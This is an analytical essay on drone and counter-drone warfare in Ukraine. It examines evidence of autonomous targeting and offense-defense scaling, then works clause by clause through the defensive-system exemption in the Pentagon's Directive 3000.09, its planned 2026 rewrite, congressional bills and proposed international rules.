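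Russia responded with better antennas, decoys and more drones. By the end of 2025, its drones had 16-element antennas, which can suppress signals from the direction of a jammer, so the defence needed jammers in more places. In Anokhin's monthly figures, the share of launched drones that hit something rose from 2.6 per cent in February 2025 to 15.7 per cent in April and 18.7 per cent in October. He considers the constant use of many drones the most important factor, but that can't explain the jump in spring, because Russia launched 38 per cent fewer drones in April than in February. The other causes he lists fit better: the new antennas, targets closer to the border, and cameras with radio modems that let an operator change a drone's course in flight.

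Russia changed how its drones flew in response to interceptor drones. According to a February 2026 report in The Economist, relayed by DroneXL, Russian operators noticed that the American-made Merops interceptor attacked from below, and they began flying their Shaheds lower. Later, the Shaheds also made random turns every few minutes to confuse the interceptor's targeting software. Each turn moves the point where the two drones would meet, so the interceptor uses more time and battery power to reach its target.

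Jet engines then let many drones fly too high for machine guns. Ukrainian military intelligence examined an almost intact Geran-5 K5-K, a model that Russia began using in early autumn 2026. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*, it cruises at over 450 km/h and can fly at up to 6 km. It reportedly reaches the 1,000 km/h quoted in headlines only in certain manoeuvres. If a dive is one of them, it could descend from 6 km in about 22 seconds, compared with 48 at 450 km/h. The jet models fly at 7 to 10 km, according to a member of parliament quoted in NV's *Russian jet Shaheds fly too high for short-range air defenses*. The intelligence figure is probably more reliable because it comes from an examined drone, but even 6 km is far above machine-gun range.

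Russia also looked for ways to steer its drones from a distance. In January 2026, Shaheds guided through Starlink hit a moving train. SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals in early February, and Russia turned to mesh radios, which let drones relay signals to one another. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes relay chains that begin at ground stations near the front or the borders of Russia and Belarus. In September, Russia released footage of a Geran-5 hitting a business centre in Kyiv. A second jet drone circled nearly 3 km above, relaying the signal and filming the strike.

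Operators could now pick out a building in the capital and correct a drone's course, even where Ukraine was jamming satellite navigation. The relay drones also became valuable targets, since shooting one down can cut off others. But a mesh network can have several parallel paths, so the defence may have to destroy more than one relay.

Kyiv responded by jamming the mesh links from hundreds of sites across the city. Safronov (2026), in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*, reported on 2 November that the work had taken a few weeks. Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser on defence technology, said the jamming had forced Russia to pause and modify its drones.

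A month later, on 2 December, 29 jet drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people. According to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, Beskrestnov said the city was jamming both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones relied on onboard guidance and struck more or less anywhere. If he is right, jamming made the drones less accurate but did not stop them, which may protect a power station but does little for people in the surrounding streets.

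### What is documented about autonomy

A drone can be "autonomous" in several ways. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study published with the outlet AIN, distinguishes between navigation, lock-on and target selection. A drone that navigates by images compares what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground, as American Tomahawk missiles did in the 1980s. It can stay on its route without satellite signals, but a person has still chosen the destination. With lock-on, which some interceptor drones use, an operator still selects the object. The software decides what to hit only when it performs target selection.

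| Function | Evidence in Russian weapons | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation by images | Ukrainian intelligence found a system called Susanin in the Geran-4 and the Geran-5 K5-K | Strong: examined hardware |
| Lock-on | The K5-K contains a tracker; both sides use lock-on widely | Strong |
| Target selection by a small drone | Computers and code from Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia | Fairly strong, but depends on Ukrainian accounts of the code |
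| Target selection by jet drones over Kyiv | Beskrestnov's statement of 2 December | Weak without hardware or code |
| Target selection by a cruise missile | The same type of computer in an S-71M Monokhrom | Weak: a computer can have other uses |

The best-documented case of target selection is an attack that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises The New York Times's investigation of it. The Molniya drone that killed them flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for a link to an operator. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model. Ukrainian experts said they could read the software's code and see what kinds of targets it had learned to recognise.

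The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drones at the end, but a drone on a preset route wouldn't need an operator's link either. The evidence that the drones selected their own targets therefore comes mainly from the code. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the software had learned to recognise propane tanks, but that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching any. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Meduza and Ruberry, 2026) calls the drone fully autonomous, which is slightly misleading because an operator had programmed it to fly to that petrol station.

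The Molniya is a different type of drone from the jets over Kyiv. The scattered damage on 2 December could mean either that the jets' software was choosing targets badly or that the jets had lost their way. Beskrestnov said that Shaheds normally search for a target after losing remote guidance, and that Russia used a different algorithm that day, but he did not explain the difference. A recovered computer with a list of target types would settle the question. Rumours are less reliable evidence, and Vivdych reports that an adviser to Zelensky denied one about an extra electric motor for silent approaches.

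### Testing the spiral

The best evidence for the spiral is that Russia keeps replacing links that Ukraine or SpaceX disrupts, and a drone without a link has none to disrupt or replace. Self-guided drones could arrive in larger groups. Anokhin suggests that the need for trained operators and special equipment may already be limiting launches, and onboard target selection would remove that limit. The drones could also approach from any direction, because they would not need to stay within range of a relay.

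Drones that can ignore jamming could quickly saturate a defence. In the earlier example of 20 crews, about 14 times as many drones got through when the raid grew from 200 to 300. Jamming that diverts 100 of 300 drones leaves the crews facing 200, but if it stops working they face all 300. Replacing jamming is also expensive. Beskrestnov points out that Ukraine makes its own jamming equipment but has to import effective missiles.

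But the crews in that example run out of attempts, and automatic permission to fire would give them few more. A drone that chooses its own target flies no faster than one with a pilot. It can be harder to rank, because it may turn towards a new target at the last moment, but drones with operators can do this too.

Speed, mass and low cost explain much of the rest. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* (2025) attributes the success of saturation attacks to quantity and simultaneity, not to the technical superiority of any one weapon. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) explains the effect of cheap drones with older models of combat, including Hughes's salvo equations, that assume nothing about autonomy. In the earlier figures, jet drones get through more often than propeller drones. Many targets, such as power stations, don't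 move, so a drone with preset coordinates and image navigation can attack them without having to recognise them.

Attackers can also tolerate more error than defenders. The Molfar study argues that even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. At that rate, an attacker needs 40 drones to send 30 at the right kind of target. A defender can't make up for mistakes by firing more, because the wrong target may be an airliner. The case for autonomy is therefore weaker in defence than in attack.

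Better data could show whether autonomy or speed and mass matter more.

| What to measure | If autonomy is the main cause | If speed and mass are |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in recovered drones | A growing share can recognise types of target | Most contain only a route or coordinates |
| Jet and propeller drones with the same guidance | Both get through about equally often | Jets get through more often |
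| The same model with and without target selection | The version with it gets through more often under jamming | Little difference |
| What the drones hit | More trains, vehicles and other things that move | Mostly fixed sites |
| Why the defence missed them | Jamming failed, or a late turn spoiled a shot | No weapon could reach them, or none was free |

Recovered drones are a biased sample because those that explode leave less to examine. The last row would need records from the crews, including when each shot became possible and when someone approved it. The records would support the second half of the spiral claim if they showed that many drones got through because approval came a few seconds late, but not if the crews had no weapon that could reach the drones.

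### If both sides have many more drones

Even without a spiral, both sides may end up with far more drones. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when both sides' forces grow together, this often helps the attacker at first, because it then has enough forces to exploit gaps in the defence, but later helps the defender, who can eventually fill every gap.

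The ground-invasion model can be adapted to drones. Suppose a country has ten towns and divides its interceptor drones equally among them. Each interceptor destroys one attacking drone. At most 100 attacking drones can approach a town at once, and the enemy chooses which towns to attack after the country has placed its interceptors.

| Drones on each side | Interceptors per town | Towns attacked | Leakers |
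|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 90 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 210 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| 700 | 70 | 7 | 210 |
| 900 | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The two sides are equal in every row, yet the number of leakers rises and then falls to zero. The fall to zero depends on the limit of 100 attackers per town and on perfect interceptors. Without the limit, an attacker with 1,000 drones could send them all to one town, and 900 would get through. With a kill probability of 0.7, 300 would get through in the last row.

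Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence ever reaches the point where growth helps the defender. They use the formula

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a missile which gets past the defence hits. If P is 0.7, Q is 1 and the defender fires two interceptors per missile, ten missiles produce 0.9 hits on average and 100 missiles produce nine. The defender could escape this only by surrounding the target with so many interceptors that no path remained open, and by then the interceptors would probably get in one another's way.

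Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might differ from missiles, because defending drones could hover, coordinate closely and attack several drones in turn. They consider an eventual advantage for defending swarms plausible but far from certain. Most of Ukraine's interceptors can't do this yet, so for now they are more like missile interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also covers only a single round, whereas real attackers can come in waves, which makes any limit on how many can approach at once less useful to the defender.

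Anokhin's figures are consistent with the early stage, when growth favours the attacker. Between January and December 2025, monthly launches roughly doubled while hits rose from 90 to 886, even though Ukraine was expanding its defences. Russia was also improving its drones, so these figures don't isolate the effect of growth. Garfinkel and Dafoe warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) that new kinds of weapon are harder to predict than larger numbers of existing ones. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues complain in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that researchers have largely assumed, without testing, that new technologies make attacking easier.

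### Weapons that can stop many drones

A weapon that can stop several drones with one shot would change these calculations. In August 2025, the American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas microwave weapon in Indiana. Epirus said the weapon disabled all 61 drones in the trial, 49 of them at once. British soldiers tested another radio-wave weapon that year, and the Ministry of Defence said the weapon had defeated more than 100 drones in total across its trials.

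These results are impressive, but they came from arranged trials, and the 49 drones were small quadcopters. Larger attack drones may have better-protected electronics. The British weapon had a range of about 1 km, which a drone at 450 km/h crosses in eight seconds, so defenders would have to put such weapons close to what they protect. They would also have to keep their own interceptor drones out of the beam.

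Microwave weapons also weaken the argument that large swarms require automatic fire. If one pulse can disable 49 drones, an officer makes one decision instead of 49. The officer still needs to know that nothing friendly is in the beam, but can check one part of the sky instead of many separate tracks.

A laser has to engage drones one at a time, so the faster they fly, the fewer it can hit before they arrive. Suppose a laser has a range of 2 km and needs eight seconds per drone, including the time to aim at the next. It could stop five propeller drones flying towards it together at 180 km/h, but only two jet drones at 450 km/h. Lasers can still hit fast targets. Britain said in November 2025 that its DragonFire laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 km/h.

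Lasers have had more modest results in operations. The American border laser has shot down too few drones to show how it would perform against a swarm. Ukraine used a laser against jet drones in November, but Katola reports that a presidential adviser thinks it is too early to discuss mass production.

Guns can fire proximity-fused shells, which explode when they sense an object nearby, so a shell can miss by a few metres and still destroy the drone. These shells mainly raise the kill probability per shot, because one burst will seldom destroy several drones unless they fly very close together. They can't reach a jet drone flying at 6 km, though they may protect the site it dives towards.

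### Two automatic systems facing each other

Automatic weapons could also set each other off before anyone has time to intervene. The usual comparison is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. The danger depends on how strongly each side's system reacts to the other's. If each shot provokes an average of half a shot in return, the first shot leads to an average of two in total. If each provokes an average of one or more, the exchange can continue until someone stops it or the weapons run out.

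Interception without retaliation keeps this number close to zero. Shooting down a drone over one's own territory gives the other side's air defence nothing new to shoot at. A system that automatically fired back at the launch site would be much more dangerous, because the other side would then face an incoming attack. If that side also retaliated automatically, the exchange could continue without either government making a decision.

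A defensive system can still provoke an attack. In the 2003 case described earlier, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery. If the aircraft had responded automatically, there would have been even less time to discover that both were on the same side. A government could also retaliate if a defensive system mistakenly shot down a crewed aircraft, but it would usually have hours to find out what had happened.

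Interceptor drones could cause a similar problem along a shared border. If one crosses while chasing an attacker, the neighbour's automatic defence may treat it as an intruder and launch its own interceptors, which may then cross in the other direction. Making interceptors turn back 5 km before the border would reduce this risk, but a propeller drone coming from the other side would then fly for another 100 seconds before an interceptor could reach it.

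## Writing a rule that exempts defensive systems

The United States has had a written exemption for defensive systems since 2012, in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode therefore counts as an autonomous weapon.

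Such a weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Paragraph 1.2.d lists four kinds of system that can skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected and have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised systems that protect bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles with people in them from time-critical or saturation attacks
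- operator-supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

### What an exempt system still has to pass

The exemption covers only the senior review. An exempt weapon still has to go through realistic testing, whichever route the Pentagon uses to buy it, and lawyers must check it against the law of war. Its design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its operators need training. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it has to stop or prompt for further input. Commanders can't use it outside the exempt purposes without senior approval.

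The legal reviews continue even where the Pentagon is trying to move faster. Vincent reports that Hegseth, in his November memo, told officials to send completed legal reviews to the department's top lawyer through the counter-drone task force.

Skipping the senior review still removes two useful checks. Before development, three senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", which would include airliners and friendly jets. A general requirement to keep unintended engagements to acceptable levels also applies to exempt systems, but those officials don't have to confirm that the design meets it.

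The other check applies when a weapon changes. A weapon that has passed the senior review needs another if its algorithms, its targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially, whereas an exempt weapon needs only further testing. This difference affects the air defence systems that the exemption covers, because their software has to change often as attackers keep changing their drones.

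The service or agency that wants the weapon largely decides for itself whether the exemption applies. A working group can advise, but only when asked. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, an annotated copy of the directive, Scharre (2023) welcomes a new duty to document each decision that a weapon doesn't need the review. He led the group that drafted the original directive, and compares the new duty to adding a box to tick in the buying process. An inspector can check the record later, but nobody outside the programme has to agree with the decision when it is made.

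Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the directive's senior review. This could mean that every weapon qualified for an exemption, or that the Pentagon was developing few autonomous weapons outside the exemptions. In 2023, an official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through the review since.

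### What each limit means

An operator-supervised system is one that lets an operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition describes the weapon's design and sets no minimum time for a person to react. A Phalanx gun that gives its operator about 16 seconds after its radar locks on could qualify, and so might a system that fires within six seconds. The Patriot battery whose crew had reportedly taken cover in 2003 would still have been operator-supervised by design, although leaving it unattended would be hard to reconcile with the commander's duty to use it with appropriate care. A stricter clause could require a trained person at the controls and a minimum number of seconds in which that person can still stop the engagement.

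"Materiel targets" means equipment, which includes crewed aircraft, and Scharre lists aircraft among the objects that an exempt system may target. The term therefore protects soldiers on foot but not people inside an aircraft. The usual case for automatic defence relies partly on the target having nobody aboard, so a clause limited to "uncrewed targets" would match it better and still cover missiles and drones. Systems meant to engage crewed bombers automatically would then need the senior review, which seems reasonable given the friendly-fire record.

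The directive doesn't define "time-critical" or "saturation", and an attack qualifies if it is either. A single missile that leaves a ship 82 seconds to respond is time-critical. A raid by 100 propeller drones may be a saturation attack even if the crews have minutes for each drone and could approve every shot. The exemption can therefore cover automatic fire even where requiring human approval would barely weaken the defence. Replacing "or" with "and" would be too strict, because it would exclude the single missile. A better test would be whether requiring approval for each shot would let substantially more weapons through.

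"Local defense" is also undefined. The 2012 version required the weapon to be at the place it protected, so the meaning of "local" was fairly clear. Now the weapon can be elsewhere, and the text doesn't indicate how far away it can be. "Installation" is similarly vague. An air base is clearly an installation and a power station may be one, but the term is hard to apply to a whole city.

Requiring people to be in the protected place limits the exemption to cases where lives are at risk on the defended side. The requirement doesn't apply to the defense of uncrewed vehicles, which the Pentagon added to the exemption in 2023.

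### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The older text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with minor corrections from 2017.

| Subject | 2012 wording | 2023 wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" | None; an operator is "a person" |
| Targets | Any "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" | Little or none |
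| Type of attack | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same | None |
| Fixed sites | "Static defense of manned installations" | Adds networked defence from another location | The weapon can be away from the site |
| Crewed platforms | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense" | Another ship or vehicle can do the firing |
| Uncrewed vehicles | No defensive exemption | Exempt if an operator supervises and the targets are equipment | New exemption |
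| Waiver of the senior review | All three reviewing officials ask; the legal review stays | Any one of four officials can ask | Easier to request |

Scharre thinks the change from "humans" to "materiel" left the substance of the rule the same, although the new wording looks less protective. He is probably right, because neither version bans weapons that select people as targets. Both only exclude such weapons from the exemption, so they need the senior review. Human Rights Watch objects that the deputy defence secretary can waive even that review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 text expressly barred the deputy secretary from waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews.

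Allowing networked defence makes military sense because the best place to stop a drone is often well before it reaches its target. But Scharre points out that people beside a weapon can shut it down by hand if it malfunctions. If the weapon is 30 km away, the operator depends on a data link, and the same fault or jamming could block both the information the weapon receives and the order to stop. A safer rule would require any remote weapon that loses its link to switch to the fallback described earlier, firing automatically only at objects on a ballistic path.

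The 2012 text required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle be unable to select new targets after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 text omits this requirement. A drone that selects new targets by itself would have an autonomous mode, so it would usually need the senior review anyway, but one of the defensive clauses might exempt an interceptor drone.

The clause for uncrewed vehicles is the weakest part of the new wording. Scharre notes that it lacks the conditions about local defence and time-critical or saturation attacks. It also lacks the word "intercept". A system protecting a drone boat could arguably fire at a crewed vessel that seemed about to attack and still be exempt.

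These looser limits apply where there is less to protect. In the earlier formula for the net benefit of a shot, if debris and the cost of the interceptor are left out, a shot is worthwhile only when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds

L / (L + V)

where L is the loss from destroying an innocent aircraft and V is the damage a hostile one would do. With L at 1,000 and V at 10, the probability has to exceed 99 per cent. If V falls to 1 because nobody is aboard the boat, it has to exceed 99.9 per cent. The defence of an uncrewed boat should therefore meet a stricter standard of identification than the defence of a ship with a crew.

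The next table applies the 2023 wording to several cases. An operator can stop the weapon in all of them except the last.

| Case | Exempt from the senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ship fires automatically at a sea-skimming missile | Yes | Time-critical attack on a platform with people aboard |
| A battery 30 km away automatically defends an air base against a mass raid | Yes, since 2023 | Networked defence of an installation |
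| Interceptor drones automatically defend a whole city | Unclear | "Local" and "installation" are vague |
| An operator selects each target, and the interceptor has no autonomous mode | Yes | Semi-autonomous, whether or not it is defensive |
| A base's defences automatically fire back at a launch site | No | Hitting the launcher doesn't intercept the attack |
| A drone boat's gun automatically fires at one slow drone | Yes, since 2023 | The clause for uncrewed vehicles doesn't require a time-critical or saturation attack |
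| A jammer acts against drones with nobody supervising it | Probably | The clause for non-lethal force doesn't require supervision |

Operators could also approve a group of targets at once, which could speed up the defence against a saturation attack without using the defensive exemption. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An officer who approves 30 tracks on a screen would probably meet this definition. Approving anything that looks like a Shahed would not, because a general type of target doesn't count as a specific group.

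Approving a group as a single target works less well once the group breaks up. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it isn't clear whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks. A raid that splits up over several towns raises the same problem, and new tracks may join it after the officer's approval. The approval should therefore cover only the tracks the officer saw, and lapse for any track the system loses and can't reliably match again.

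### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and to respect the chain of command. It contains no instructions about defensive systems.

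The deadline was 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* still described the update as an opportunity for the Pentagon, and there seem to have been no public reports of a new text since. The Pentagon may have finished the update without announcing it, in which case the wording analysed here may no longer be in force.

An update could affect the defensive exemption without changing paragraph 1.2.d. If the Pentagon decided that the senior review was an unnecessary barrier and abolished it, the exemption would have no effect, and weapons that attack would face the same procedure as weapons that intercept. Anyone comparing a new text with the 2023 one should therefore start with paragraph 1.2.c, which contains the review.

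Some critics worry most about the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also suggested that an enemy might trick a hastily deployed system into causing such an incident, so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. This is a particular danger for an exempt air defence system, because an enemy can choose what to fly towards it.

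Other proposals concern what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would help with networked defence, where each battery may look like local defence even if a single program assigns targets to 20 of them across a country.

### What Congress has required and proposed

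According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

The duty to report waivers doesn't cover exempt systems, because they never needed the senior review that a waiver lifts. The Pentagon could therefore deploy many automatic interceptors under paragraph 1.2.d and truthfully report no waivers. The annual report might fill this gap, depending on whether operator-supervised systems count as "lethal autonomous weapons". The directive's definition includes them, but the Congressional Research Service treats them as a separate category. Congress could settle the matter by requiring a list of every system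 the Pentagon has declared exempt, with the reason for each.

Confusion over these categories also matters in contracts. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. If "fully autonomous" covers every weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, a ban on using Claude in such weapons would include a Patriot battery in automatic mode. If it covers only weapons that nobody supervises, the ban would not apply to most missile defence. Two parties could sign a clause and later disagree about which meaning they had agreed to, so the clause should say whether it applies to missile defence.

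The dispute also reached Congress. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a Senate draft of the annual defence bill that would essentially ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill in June. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the bill would write the Pentagon's review process into law, along with testing requirements and a central record of incidents. That record could be the most useful part for defensive systems if it includes mistaken engagements that a crew stopped in time.

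Small Wars Journal reports that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would put the 2023 directive into law and so block a rewrite that removed people from decisions to use force. The amendment would give less protection than this suggests, because the directive already allows weapons to select and engage targets without a person approving each shot. If the law also copied paragraph 1.2.d, the loose clause for uncrewed vehicles would stay in force until Congress changed it.

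In the House, Barrett's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would instead prohibit autonomous weapons from using "offensive lethal force" without appropriate human judgement, and would let the defence secretary waive the ban. It needs no exemption for defensive weapons because the ban covers only offensive force. But the ban's scope then depends on the meaning of "offensive". Destroying a launcher just before it fires could count as either offensive or defensive, whereas the directive's term "intercept" is much clearer in this case.

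Public statements sometimes make the existing rule sound stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement, apparently from the Pentagon, that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop". In the usual sense of the phrase, this is wrong, because the directive expressly provides for systems that engage targets without an operator's approval. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment" in the directive can mean decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

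### How others draw the line

The directive exempts defensive systems partly because of their purpose. Most treaty proposals instead start from what a weapon targets and how much control people have over it. Human Rights Watch wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. All other autonomous weapons would be lawful only under such control. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that Human Rights Watch helped to found, supports at least part of this proposal.

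Missile defence could satisfy this proposal, but it would have to meet the same conditions as any other weapon. Human Rights Watch accepts that the directive's exception for time-critical and saturation attacks "may be legitimate". It objects more strongly to the waiver and to the vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed similar bans since 2021, covering autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on how long, over what area and on what scale the weapons operate, and on the situations in which armed forces use them. It suggests, for example, using them only where no civilians are present, a condition that a ship far from air routes could meet but a battery defending Kyiv could not. Applied strictly, this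 limit would restrict automatic defence most where a missile or drone that got through would kill the most civilians. Treaty drafters would need either an exception for intercepting uncrewed weapons or a rule that weighs the danger from debris and misidentification against the danger from the attack.

Some states want no new treaty. The United States has argued that voluntary commitments are enough, and in 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct, which won little support. By November 2024, 58 states had backed a later American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. American officials also argue that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties by making strikes more accurate. This argument is more plausible when the targets are ballistic missiles than when they are objects tracked near an open airport.

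By early 2023, more than 70 countries supported a treaty on autonomous weapons that combined bans with limits. Talks began in Geneva in 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block an agreement. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security called progress modest and blamed the delay partly on disagreement over how to define an autonomous weapon. A definition like the Pentagon's includes automatic missile defences, and the many countries that already own them would probably want an exemption before they signed. A narrower definition that left out supervised weapons would make that exemption unnecessary, but it would also leave supervised weapons used for attack outside the treaty.

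## Checking whether the exemption stays within its limits

Even a well-written exemption depends on what happens after approval, because a crew can move the weapon and its maker can change its software. The case for automatic interception assumes that the weapon fires only at uncrewed weapons in flight, only near what it protects, only for a short time, only while a trained person can stop it, and only against an attack already under way. Containment means that automatic fire stays within all five limits. A crew that uses the weapon outside these limits but approves each shot hasn't broken the exemption, though this may show how easily someone could break it.

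### What the weapon fires at

Moving Phalanx from ships to land bases narrowed its list of targets, because only the ship version can fire at fast boats, which have people aboard. Whether a ship's automatic mode can target boats depends on its settings, which outsiders can't see.

Sentry guns defend a fixed place, but they target people. The maker of the South Korean gun mentioned earlier says all current users require a person's approval to fire, but another customer could run it in automatic mode. An exemption based only on defensive purpose and fixed location would cover that use.

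Ukraine's interceptor drones also hit reconnaissance drones, which are uncrewed and were their original targets. Brave1 asked companies in April 2024 for a way to shoot down Orlan, ZALA and SuperCam reconnaissance drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Drone-on-Drone War*. Russia's defence ministry says its Sokol-I interceptor hits several types of Ukrainian drone, which are also uncrewed (Rozouvan, in *Russia's Sokol-I interceptor used against Ukraine's Leleka, Blyskavka, Hornet UAVs*).

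The evidence on helicopters is less clear. *Ukraine downs Russian helicopter with new drone* (Bar, 2025) cites a Ukrainian commander who said an interception drone had shot down a Russian combat helicopter, but the type of drone is unconfirmed. In March 2026, a drone brought down a Ka-52 attack helicopter. Army Recognition's *Ukraine's fiber-optic drone shoots down Russian Ka-52 attack helicopter in flight* identifies the drone as a fibre-optic FPV (first-person-view) drone, which a pilot steers through a cable while watching its camera. Other piloted drones then killed the crew as they tried to escape on the ground, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Fiber-Optic FPV Drone Downs $16M Russian Ka-52 Near Pokrovsk*. The March case therefore involved neither an interceptor drone nor automatic fire.

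Some interceptor drones can also hit ground targets, though no public report seems to document one doing so. *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the LITAVR as a drone for both aerial targets and ground strikes. The cheaper version of another interceptor, the Tsyklop, is also meant for both, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's newest drone hunter doesn't chase its prey. It climbs above it* (2026). Tsyklops have been at the front for several years, so ground strikes may have gone unreported.

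Guidance software has also moved between attack and defence, mostly from attack to defence in the documented cases. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sold a guidance module for strike drones before it offered one that helps interceptors find Shaheds. Dozens of other manufacturers have fitted its modules, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* (2026). The company also sells an autonomous bombing module, and its strike module has guided a drone into an enemy boat (Ukraine's Arms Monitor, *The Fourth Law*). A Russian firm considered turning an existing attack drone into an interceptor, according to Militarnyi's *Rebels Gain Access to Secret Russian UBB-M Interceptor Project* (2026).

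An inspector can check the limit on targets by running the software on recorded images of airliners, helicopters, lorries and people, and counting how often it would attack. Some lock-on software follows whatever the pilot marks on the screen, and would fail this test unless its maker designed it to reject certain targets.

### Where it fires

On 13 May 2023, Ukrainian Patriots shot down three Russian helicopters and two jets over Russia's Bryansk region. Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat said this took five minutes and that the Russians had been bombing northern Ukraine from that region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force confirms Patriot use to down three helicopters, two bombers* (2023). American colonel Rosanna Clemente later said that some Ukrainian Patriots protected fixed sites while others carried out ambushes, or "SAMbushes", after the abbreviation for surface-to-air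 missile (Kyiv Post).

Political limits on where weapons may be used can also change. Germany and Ukraine had disagreed over the use of German-supplied weapons inside Russia, but German officials later approved firing Patriots at aircraft in Russian airspace, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Army Officer Confirms Russian A-50 Radar Jet Was Shot Down*.

The launchers may never have left Ukraine, so a rule about where launchers are placed might not have covered the ambush. The limit needs to cover two distances, one from the protected site to the launcher and one from the site to the interception. Published accounts don't give the firing mode, but people probably chose the targets, since this was a planned ambush of crewed aircraft. The case shows that a defensive weapon can operate far from a fixed site, but it is weaker evidence about automatic fire.

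Interceptor drones are easier to move. A Tsyklop has shot down a Shahed over Russia's Kursk region. In April 2026, a Ukrainian brigade launched a Sting from an uncrewed boat and hit a Shahed, according to Military Times' *In first, Ukrainian unmanned vessel launches interceptor to knock out Shahed drone* (2026). The defence publisher Janes identified what appear to be LITAVRs on a Ukrainian helicopter.

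The LITAVR has a listed range of 40 km, but one flew more than 80 km from its launch point. A Phalanx opens fire at about two miles (3.2 km). With a range of 40 km, the LITAVR covers roughly 150 times the area that a Phalanx does, and with a range of 80 km, more than 600 times.

Flight logs can show whether a drone stayed inside its permitted area, and inspectors can check them against radar records and the places where wreckage fell. Software can also make a drone turn back at a boundary, but it has to work even when an enemy jams satellite navigation. A smaller battery is a cruder way to limit range, but a software update can't remove that limit.

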